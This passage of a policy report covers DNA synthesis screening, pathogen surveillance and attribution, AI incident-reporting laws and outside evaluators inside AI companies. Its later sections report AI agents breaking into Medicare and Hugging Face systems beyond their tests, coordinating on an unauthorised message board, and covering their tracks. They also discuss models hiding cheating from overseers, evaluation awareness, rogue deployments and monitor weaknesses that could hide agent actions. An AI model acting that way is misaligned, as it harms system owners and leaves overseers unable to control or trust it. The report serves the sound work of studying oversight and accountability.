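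In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested four patched tools on much shorter sequences (*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved on their first results. One of the weaker tools had mostly erred by flagging harmless sequences. On sequences of 50 nucleotides (letters of the genetic code), the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 means every verdict was right and 0 means the verdicts were no better than chance. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that patched tools remain effective against widely used design software, but they expect this to change as the software improves. Tools that predict what a sequence does, rather than check what it resembles, are not ready for use.

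All these tests measured only software, and a company with excellent software can still ship a flagged order if an employee accepts a poor explanation. In 2024 UNMC, an American university medical centre, carried a report about researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had tested the industry's practice and called the result alarming.

Nobody knows how often screening stops real wrongdoers, because so few seem to have tried. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier, told reporters that "close to zero" people had attempted to produce malicious proteins. Almost every flagged order will therefore come from an honest customer, as explained in the earlier calculation of false alarms.

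### Why every supplier matters

A customer refused by one company can try another, so the protection from screening depends largely on the suppliers that screen least well. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so American rules alone would leave a large part of the market uncovered.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if 80% screened and 90% of those passed the test, only about 72% of suppliers would catch a dangerous order. Someone with bad intentions would not choose a supplier at random, so the chance of catching them could be lower still.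 For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want to keep it unclear which suppliers might let an order through. This is sensible, but it makes verification harder, because the public and other governments cannot check a supplier's record if its test results are secret.

A laboratory with a bench-top synthesiser can print DNA in its own building instead of ordering each sequence from a supplier, so somebody has to check the buyer before the sale and the machine has to check each sequence before printing it. A drug company may not want to send every sequence it tries to an outside screening service, because this could expose trade secrets. Cryptographic methods can reduce this problem by letting the service compare a sequence with its database without being able to read the sequence.

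### Which rules bind suppliers?

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new DNA screening policy, NSTM-6, 15 months after the deadline set by Executive Order 14292, which also led to the new gain-of-function rules. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, explains the policy's terms. Anyone who receives federal life sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and bench-top machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework it replaces initially set the minimum at 200 nucleotides, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

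The new policy relies less on suppliers' assurances. NIST will test the screening software, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and run mock attacks on both software and suppliers. New bench-top machines will have to refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

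The policy will not take full effect until October 2027, and NIST's part depends on money that the government has not guaranteed. A future administration could also revise the policy. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many bench-top machines already in use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but does not require them to.

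Its biggest limitation is that it does not cover privately funded buyers. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, a Senate bill from Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require every company that sells to American customers to screen, with audits and adversarial tests. A House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and NTI wants the next Congress to combine them.

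Mandatory screening and record-keeping have broad support. In June, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for both in an open letter (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). ChinaTalk lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its supporters. Large American DNA companies also favour a law covering the whole market, partly because they now compete with firms that save money by not screening.

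| Rule | Status | Who has to screen |
|---|---|---|
| US policy of November 2026 | Executive policy, phasing in until October 2027 | Suppliers that want federally funded customers |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Bill | All suppliers selling to US customers |
| EU Biotech Act | European Commission proposal of December 2025 | Suppliers of synthetic DNA and bench-top machines in the EU |
| UK screening guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary | Nobody, though the government asks suppliers and buyers to follow it |
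| China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 | Law in force | Nobody by name, though buyers must register purchases of listed equipment and biological agents |

Some laws cover synthetic DNA but don't require suppliers to screen orders. American select agent rules apply to genetic material that can produce a listed virus, whoever paid for it. The EU requires export licences for some genetic material from listed pathogens.

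*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American screening rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers. That seems plausible for companies that export, but a supplier that sells only at home has no such incentive. Screening is also poorly suited to verifying that governments comply with the Biological Weapons Convention, because a state can own its DNA manufacturer, and a supplier that reports a suspicious order reports it to its own government.

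### What air and sewage can show

The United States has sampled the air of its cities for dangerous bacteria since 2003, under a programme called BioWatch. The Government Accountability Office reported that the programme had produced about 150 positive results by 2014, and that officials linked none of them to an attack. The samplers had often picked up real bacterial DNA, but some of it came from naturally occurring relatives of the target organism.

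BioWatch tests for a short list of organisms. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody thought to test for. Laboratories can use it on sewage or surface swabs. However, a new pathogen may make up very little of the genetic material in sewage. If one fragment in a billion comes from the pathogen, a laboratory that reads a billion fragments will find one on average, but it has a 37% chance of finding none. Reading three billion cuts that chance to 5%, at about three times the sequencing cost. A single fragment is also weak evidence, since it may come from contamination or a harmless related organism.

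Even a pathogen identified with certainty may have an innocent source. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in samples from a London sewage works that serves about four million people. The virus descended from a live vaccine that some other countries use, and vaccinated people can pass it on. The scientists then had to sample smaller sewers upstream to learn where it was spreading. Inspectors who found a dangerous pathogen in a city's sewage would also have to trace it, and they would have to consider hospital patients and licensed research before suspecting a secret laboratory. A negative result is only weak evidence that no such laboratory exists, because a well-run weapons laboratory would sterilise its waste.

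Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a leak from where people fell ill. After the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. According to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the cases formed a line downwind of a military plant. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever it was sold, so the pattern was strong evidence of an airborne release. But the main investigation on the ground began 13 years after the outbreak, once the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the map alone could not show why the plant was making anthrax.

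### Can tests show that somebody engineered a germ?

Engineered organisms may contain combinations of genes that nature is unlikely to produce. Software can look for these, and it can sometimes guess which laboratory made a piece of DNA, because each laboratory tends to reuse the same parts and methods. In a public contest in 2020 with more than 1,300 laboratories to choose from, the best entries' first guess was right about 80% of the time, and their top ten guesses included the right laboratory about 95% of the time.

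The results are impressive, but the entrants had examples of every laboratory's earlier work, because all the sequences came from a repository where scientists share DNA. A secret laboratory's work would not be in such a repository, so the software might attribute it to the known laboratory with the most similar work, perhaps one where the secret laboratory's staff had trained.

Telling whether a whole virus is natural can be harder. In 2022, three researchers argued that the spacing of certain short sequences in the COVID-19 virus suggested somebody had assembled it in a laboratory. Critics replied that related viruses in bats contain the same sequences. The argument depended on what natural viruses look like, and scientists have sampled only a small fraction of them.

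Evidence of genetic engineering also does not prove hostile intent. Some vaccines and gene therapies contain engineered viruses, and researchers legally modify pathogens every day. A natural strain does not rule out an attack, since the anthrax in the 2001 letters was not genetically engineered. Tests for engineering may therefore help investigators decide where to look next after an unexplained outbreak, but they are a poor basis for an accusation.

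A startup called Radical Numerics says its AI model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Before anyone relies on that claim, an independent laboratory should measure how often the model misclassifies natural viruses that were not in its training data. The same digest cites the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which thinks the United States is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for a biological attack.

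### Papers, purchases and satellite images

In 2015 North Korea published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring what it called a pesticide factory. Melissa Hanham, an American analyst, identified much of the equipment in the pictures and concluded that the plant could produce anthrax on a military scale. North Korea denied this and invited the whole US Congress to visit. The photographs were good evidence that the country had obtained modern equipment despite sanctions, but they could not show which bacteria the plant's staff were growing, because a real pesticide factory would use similar machines.

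Other public evidence is also ambiguous, including changes in what scientists publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American experts on nuclear fission had stopped publishing, and he correctly suspected a secret bomb project. But a biology laboratory may also stop publishing because its grant ended, its director retired or a company bought the rights to its work.

Procurement notices and trade records may show that an institute is buying fermenters or protective suits, but rarely what it will use them for. Trade records also miss anything that a country makes at home, and customs categories are broad. Officials can have difficulty identifying a shipment even when they have it in front of them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* says that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but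 lack standard protocols for identifying it.

Satellite images can reveal construction, fences and new ventilation equipment, but ordinary high-containment laboratories need these too. Analysts can also misread changes over time. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence analysts thought activity was growing at suspected chemical weapons sites. A presidential commission later found that some of the apparent increase came from satellites photographing those sites more often. The analysts had also treated a type of tanker truck as a sign of chemical weapons, although it had ordinary uses such as fighting fires.

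Nobody appears to have measured error rates for any of this open-source evidence, as testers have for DNA screening. Testers can assemble thousands of dangerous sequences, but they have no comparably large set of secret weapons laboratories whose purchases and publications could serve as examples.

### What could an AI system learn from?

Combining many weak clues is an obvious use for AI, and the United States has proposed an AI verification system for the convention. The Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that software could read reports in many languages, find omissions in a state's declaration, and flag a sudden change in a laboratory's purchases or a drop in its publications. Much of this is useful clerical work that a person can check. For example, if the software flags a laboratory as missing from a country's yearly report, an analyst can look for it there.

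It is much harder to judge from all the clues together whether a country is violating the treaty. Suppose that 1 laboratory in 1,000 is doing weapons work, and that each of three warning signs is five times as common in weapons laboratories as in innocent ones. If the signs are independent, a laboratory that shows all three has about an 11% chance of being a violator. But a new vaccine contract could cause a surge in purchases, a halt in publications and the construction of a new building. If the three signs always appear together, the second and third add no information, and the chance is about 0.5%. Software that treats the signs as independent would then overstate the probability more than twentyfold.

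To learn how strongly such signs are correlated, developers would need data on many confirmed violators and many laboratories known to be innocent. Only three large national biological weapons programmes since 1975 are well documented: those of the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa. Detecting all three would be weak evidence that a system works well, because a system that catches only 37% of violators would still have a 5% chance of doing so. There was far less public data to search when these programmes were running. A language model's training data also probably includes the histories of all three, so it may identify Iraq's Al Hakam plant from those histories rather than from the signs.

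The innocent examples are uncertain too, because a country that nobody has caught may be complying or may be hiding its programme well. If developers label every such country innocent, they may train the software to ignore the behaviour they want it to find.

Better tests exist, though none fully replaces real cases. A government could secretly add a fictitious weapons programme to its procurement data and see whether the software finds it. Developers could also give the software only the records that existed before December 2022, then check whether it picks out the Reedley warehouse and how many legitimate businesses it flags first. Its later predictions should be recorded before anyone investigates them, so that the failures stay on record.

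The Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a one-year pilot that would measure modest outcomes, such as whether states' reports became more complete and how many questions they resolved. Those are reasonable aims for a tool that helps diplomats decide what to ask, but they would not show whether it can find a weapons programme. A government accused on the basis of the tool's results would have good reason to ask for the tool's error rate.

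## What must AI developers report, and to whom?

A company can train and test an AI model entirely on its own computers, so outsiders have fewer traces to follow than they do in biology. Governments depend mostly on what developers tell them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some of this reporting. Two of the four laws are not yet fully in effect, and most of the four give officials little means of checking whether a report is true.

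### Frameworks and risk reports

All three state laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two.

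California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the developer must also send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using its models internally, and must not lie about any of this.

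A framework of this kind is both a safety norm and a declaration. The developer writes the rules and the law requires it to follow them, so a developer worried about lawsuits has a reason to word its promises too vaguely for anyone to check.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Providers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet these duties, including by sending the AI Office a safety report for each model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and find another way to show that they comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, and models on the market before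 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

China's 2023 interim measures regulate AI services offered to the Chinese public. Providers of services that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so they do not apply to the internal use that California's rules cover. China has the shortest deadline for reporting incidents, four hours for most network operators, but it comes from a general rule on serious cybersecurity incidents and has little to do with how a model behaves.

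| Law and status | Who is covered | How fast to report an incident | Who may check | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: in force, enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | The Commission, which can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
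| California SB 53: in force | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act: from 1 January 2027 | As in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315: enacted 2026, disclosure statements from 1 January 2027 | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | An independent auditor every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
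| China's generative AI measures and incident rules: in force | Public AI services; network operators | 4 hours for most operators after a serious network incident | The internet regulator and other ministries | Fines and suspension of the service, under several laws |

### Who finds out whether a report is true?

An incident report in New York can be very short. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The report can alert an official, but it isn't enough to test the company's account because the company supplies every fact in it.

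Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. The developer must hire an outside firm each year to check whether it has complied with the act, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). It must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor can compare the framework with test records and ask why a planned test never happened. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again may hesitate to fail a client. Auditors of company accounts have the same conflict of interest, but accountancy has had a century to develop professional standards that AI auditing still lacks.

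In 2025, the California bill AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way to report misconduct, and limits on auditors who have a stake in the client. SB 813, introduced the same year, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. Because certification would be voluntary, SB 813 would probably have attracted the companies most confident of passing. A register of auditors could also help to police compulsory audits.

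The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can do all of this before any incident occurs. No American state official has a comparable right to test a model.

Using these powers requires capable staff. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on promoting AI rather than supervising it. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best-equipped public bodies in the field and has had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but it has no legal right to demand anything from companies and tests their models by agreement. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Australia promised A$29.9 million in late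 2025 to set up its own institute.

In the American states, the reports go to agencies whose main work is something else. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly prepares for fires and earthquakes, and Illinois also chose its emergency management agency. New York chose its financial regulator, which is used to examining companies that are reluctant to disclose information. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* adds that large developers will pay a levy towards the cost, so the work should depend less on the state's yearly budget.

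The state AI laws cover perhaps a dozen large developers, whereas the Federal Select Agent Program has to inspect 230 institutions, so a modest office could read everything the developers send. It would be harder to recruit people who can tell whether a claim about a model is right, because the developers want to hire them too.

Employees may be the best check on a report, since they know what it leaves out. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing safety-risk staff for disclosing a violation of the act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection leaves out contractors and most staff outside safety work, and it may not cover a worrying event that falls short of catastrophic risk. The act also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to tell anyone who uses it how they are handling the complaint. Illinois has stronger rules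 for internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

The public will learn much less than the regulators. Illinois plans to publish an anonymised summary of incidents from January 2028, according to Hoodline (2026), and the summary must omit trade secrets and anything that would harm security. Foreign governments will get only that summary unless somebody decides to tell them more.

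### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending as part of a test. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. Then, in the early hours of 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach.

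OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in and 29 days after the internal record. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

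Suppose each law had been in force and had treated this as a reportable incident, and that the time limit for reporting began on 12 August.

| Rule | Latest date for notice | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 15 August | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | 15 August | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | EU AI Office |
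| California | 27 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| What OpenAI did | 10 September | A public inbox at Services Australia |

However, the incident probably did not qualify under any of them. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and nobody was hurt. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The published accounts describe an agent defeating a website's defences rather than deceiving its developer. New York and Illinois use much the same definitions, and their deadlines did not yet apply.

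The EU code comes closest, because it mentions cyberattacks and OpenAI has signed it. But a breach of a foreign statistics portal might not count as "serious", and OpenAI could argue that an internal prototype was not yet on the European market.

None of these rules would have required anyone to tell Australia about the breach. SB 53 lets California share a report with state bodies and the federal government, but does not list foreign governments. Australia's own breach laws mostly put the duty on the organisation whose systems or data are affected, and Services Australia did not know about the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to tell the victim, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law requiring it.

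Australia now plans such a law. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is to consider compulsory reporting, with a deadline, of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)). Such a requirement would cover the Medicare case, and a new AI safety regulator could impose penalties. The bill is due in 2027, and the recommendation does not specify the length of the deadline.

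A deadline alone would have shortened only part of the delay, because all these deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident, and OpenAI took about 55 days to notice this one. A company that never reviewed its old test runs would have had nothing to report, so a strict deadline without a duty to monitor gives developers a reason not to look. Developers could also dispute when the deadline starts to run. New York and Illinois count from when a developer has grounds for a "reasonable belief", and a company that is still "validating" might claim it has not reached that point.

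Australia was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and Australian staff saw the message about 36 hours later, in a daily check. Another week passed before the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of it. A reporting law should therefore name an office that responds at any hour, and require developers to notify the victim as well as their own regulator.

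### Pledges and bills in Washington

The United States has no federal law of this kind. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that created a pre-release review of frontier models. The review is voluntary, PPC Land notes, unlike the reports that President Biden's 2023 order required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google welcomed the order.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September, is also voluntary. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that breaks the accord may embarrass itself, but it faces no fine, and no court can order it to admit the auditor.

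The FRONTIER Act, a stricter proposal before Congress, would require safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports nationwide, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the bill on 23 July. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November but had not passed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It will lapse in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it under a Democratic Congress and a Republican president.

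Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require independent evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department would need a judge's order to stop a model (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The draft sets the same minimum for casualties and damage as California's law. Its reporting duty would not have helped Australia, because the harm there was far below that minimum and the 72 hours run from the end of an assessment rather than from a break-in. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October comes closer to covering such a case because it would require developers to report any loss of control over an autonomous agent, but it is an outline and not yet a bill (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

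### Should reporting stay voluntary?

Supporters of light rules worry that lawmakers do not yet know what to ask for. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The legislature later brought the act closer to California's. A badly chosen definition can also make companies report trivial events and miss important ones. Separate state laws add to the reporting work, although Illinois will let developers meet some of the state's requirements by following an equivalent federal rule.

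The better argument for voluntary reporting is that it encourages candour. Engineers are more likely to describe a near miss if nobody can use the description against them, and regulators learn more from many frank accounts than from a few that lawyers have edited. The Australian review gave weight to this argument and recommended that the government look at legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. OpenAI's conduct supports the argument up to a point, because the company searched its own records, found the break-in and reported it although no law required it to.

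But it also chose when to report and to whom, and the victim could not object to a delay it did not know about. Voluntary reporting works worst for the incidents that would most embarrass a company. As with laboratory accidents, a developer that reports everything looks more dangerous than a rival that reports nothing. Mandatory reporting removes some of that disadvantage, which may be why two leading developers said they would accept it.

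The fines may be too small to deter developers from hiding incidents. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that officials will discover an incident it conceals. A fine of $1 million then adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of silence. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of $600 million would add $120 million. The EU figure assumes the maximum fine, which the Commission may never impose, and both figures leave out the damage to a company's reputation if a cover-up fails. Still, a seven-figure fine is minor for any company these laws cover. The AI researcher Toby Walsh made a similar point in Australia when he argued that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable. The government there is considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm.

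The two approaches suit different events. Confidential reporting with legal protection makes sense for a near miss inside a company's own test environment, where no outsider was harmed and it matters a lot that engineers speak frankly. When an agent enters somebody else's system, the owner needs to know within days to close the security gap and check for damage, and the developer's wish for more time should count for much less.

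## What can outside evaluators establish inside an AI company?

Even a frank incident report contains only what the developer noticed and decided to write down. To learn more, outsiders have to examine the developer's records and talk to its staff. In the autumn of 2026, after some shorter trials, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Evaluators enter by agreement with the company, so each company decides whom to admit and what they may see.

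### From testing a model to examining a company

Outside testing used to mean trying out a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has given independent groups early access to its models since GPT-4, and such groups tested GPT-5 before its release for hacking skill and a tendency to deceive, among other things. These tests are good at establishing what a model can do, since a model that breaks into a practice server has demonstrated that ability. They give much weaker evidence about whether a model would work against its developer, because it may behave well only when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, calls this recognition "evaluation awareness" and argues that outside evaluators need deeper access to deal with it.

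In a post of 29 September 2026, Apollo Research also argued that tests of the final model come too late. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and may use a model internally long before they release it. Apollo argued that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the one behind July's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

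Its alternative is a "training-run assessment". As Apollo Research describes it, the assessor examines intermediate checkpoints, the model's attempts at its training tasks, the rewards it received, and the developer's response to warning signs. Suppose engineers notice that a model cheats on programming exercises and start penalising the cheating whenever they catch it. The cheating disappears from the logs, either because the model stopped or because it learned to hide what it was doing. The finished model could look equally well behaved in both cases. An assessor who can test the checkpoints from before and after the penalty, and see which attempts earned a reward, has a better chance of telling which happened.

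Apollo has a stake in this argument because it intends to carry out such assessments itself. But Redwood Research, another AI safety group, makes a related criticism of final tests. Anthropic concluded that its Mythos Preview model probably had no unknown tendencies that would make it more dangerous, which assumes that Anthropic's tests would have revealed them. Redwood argues that the existing evidence does not strongly support this kind of assumption. One way to check it is to train a similar model to misbehave in a known way and see whether the tests detect it.

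Examining a company also means looking at how it uses its own models. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) now write code and run experiments inside the companies that built them. Evaluators can ask what permissions these agents have, whether a monitoring system checks their actions, and who responds when it raises an alarm. They can also interview staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

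### Four companies in one month

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Californian non-profit, carried out the broadest examination so far. It had tested models for several developers before, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described those tests as informal pilots without firm commitments on access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March.

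Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Each also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how quickly they were improving, and how the company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies approved which of their secrets could appear in the public report, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR considered this lack of approval rights an improvement on some of its earlier agreements.

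METR assessed whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. METR did not claim that any agents had started a rogue deployment.

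METR acknowledged weaknesses in the pilot. Any company could withdraw partway through without public disclosure, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left before the report named the other four. Companies could also remove any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

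These concessions probably made the report possible, since no company had to take part. But METR chose not to rank the companies, and each could delete embarrassing details, so the report's general conclusion about risk deserves more weight than its lack of criticism of any one company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's inquiry into a real incident produced firmer findings. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

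KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records, and Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave them six days at its offices. In its account, published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

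Hugging Face could see from its own systems that somebody had broken in, but only OpenAI's internal records could show how many agents took part and what they wrote to each other. The records also changed the likely explanation. Press reports described agents trying to cheat on a test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR inferred this from what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not be the real cause of its behaviour. Even so, what the agents wrote is far better evidence than an outsider could collect from the damage.

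Such an inquiry works only if the records survive unaltered. On 1 October the security firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after breaking into government websites, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Five days later METR warned that AI systems could hide evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their logging tools as carefully as other critical security systems. Before relying on a log, an evaluator therefore has to ask whether an agent could have edited it.

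### Can the monitors be fooled?

METR had already begun to test the systems meant to catch misbehaving agents. In early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, at an Anthropic employee's suggestion, and found several new vulnerabilities. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood did the same at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August.

In a pilot review of OpenAI's AI monitoring system, external evaluators could read the company's internal code and documentation and speak to some of its engineers. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, an OpenAI escort accompanied them on site, and the computers they used never left the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI has since told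 them that it fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it had in use, but they have not verified this.

A test of this sort can prove that a monitor has weaknesses, but not that all of them have been found. Two researchers found several in three weeks, which is reason to expect more. The test was still more informative than a questionnaire, because OpenAI's engineers could not have described weaknesses they did not know about.

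### Turning a promise into claims

An evaluator with access to a company's offices and systems still needs a specific question to answer. "Is this company safe?" is no easier to check than a rule to "handle dangerous pathogens responsibly". METR and Apollo favour starting from a specific claim by the developer and asking whether the evidence supports it.

METR judged the argument and the conclusion separately when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe caused by Anthropic's models automating research, relying partly on a survey of the company's staff. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to prove much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because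 of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. Separating the two judgements was useful because a developer whose weak argument goes unchallenged may rely on it again for a more capable model.

Apollo's work at OpenAI extends this method to scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could build a "safety case", a structured argument that scheming is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The promise that a model will not scheme is hard to test directly, so Apollo has replaced it with four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, an issue of his AI newsletter.

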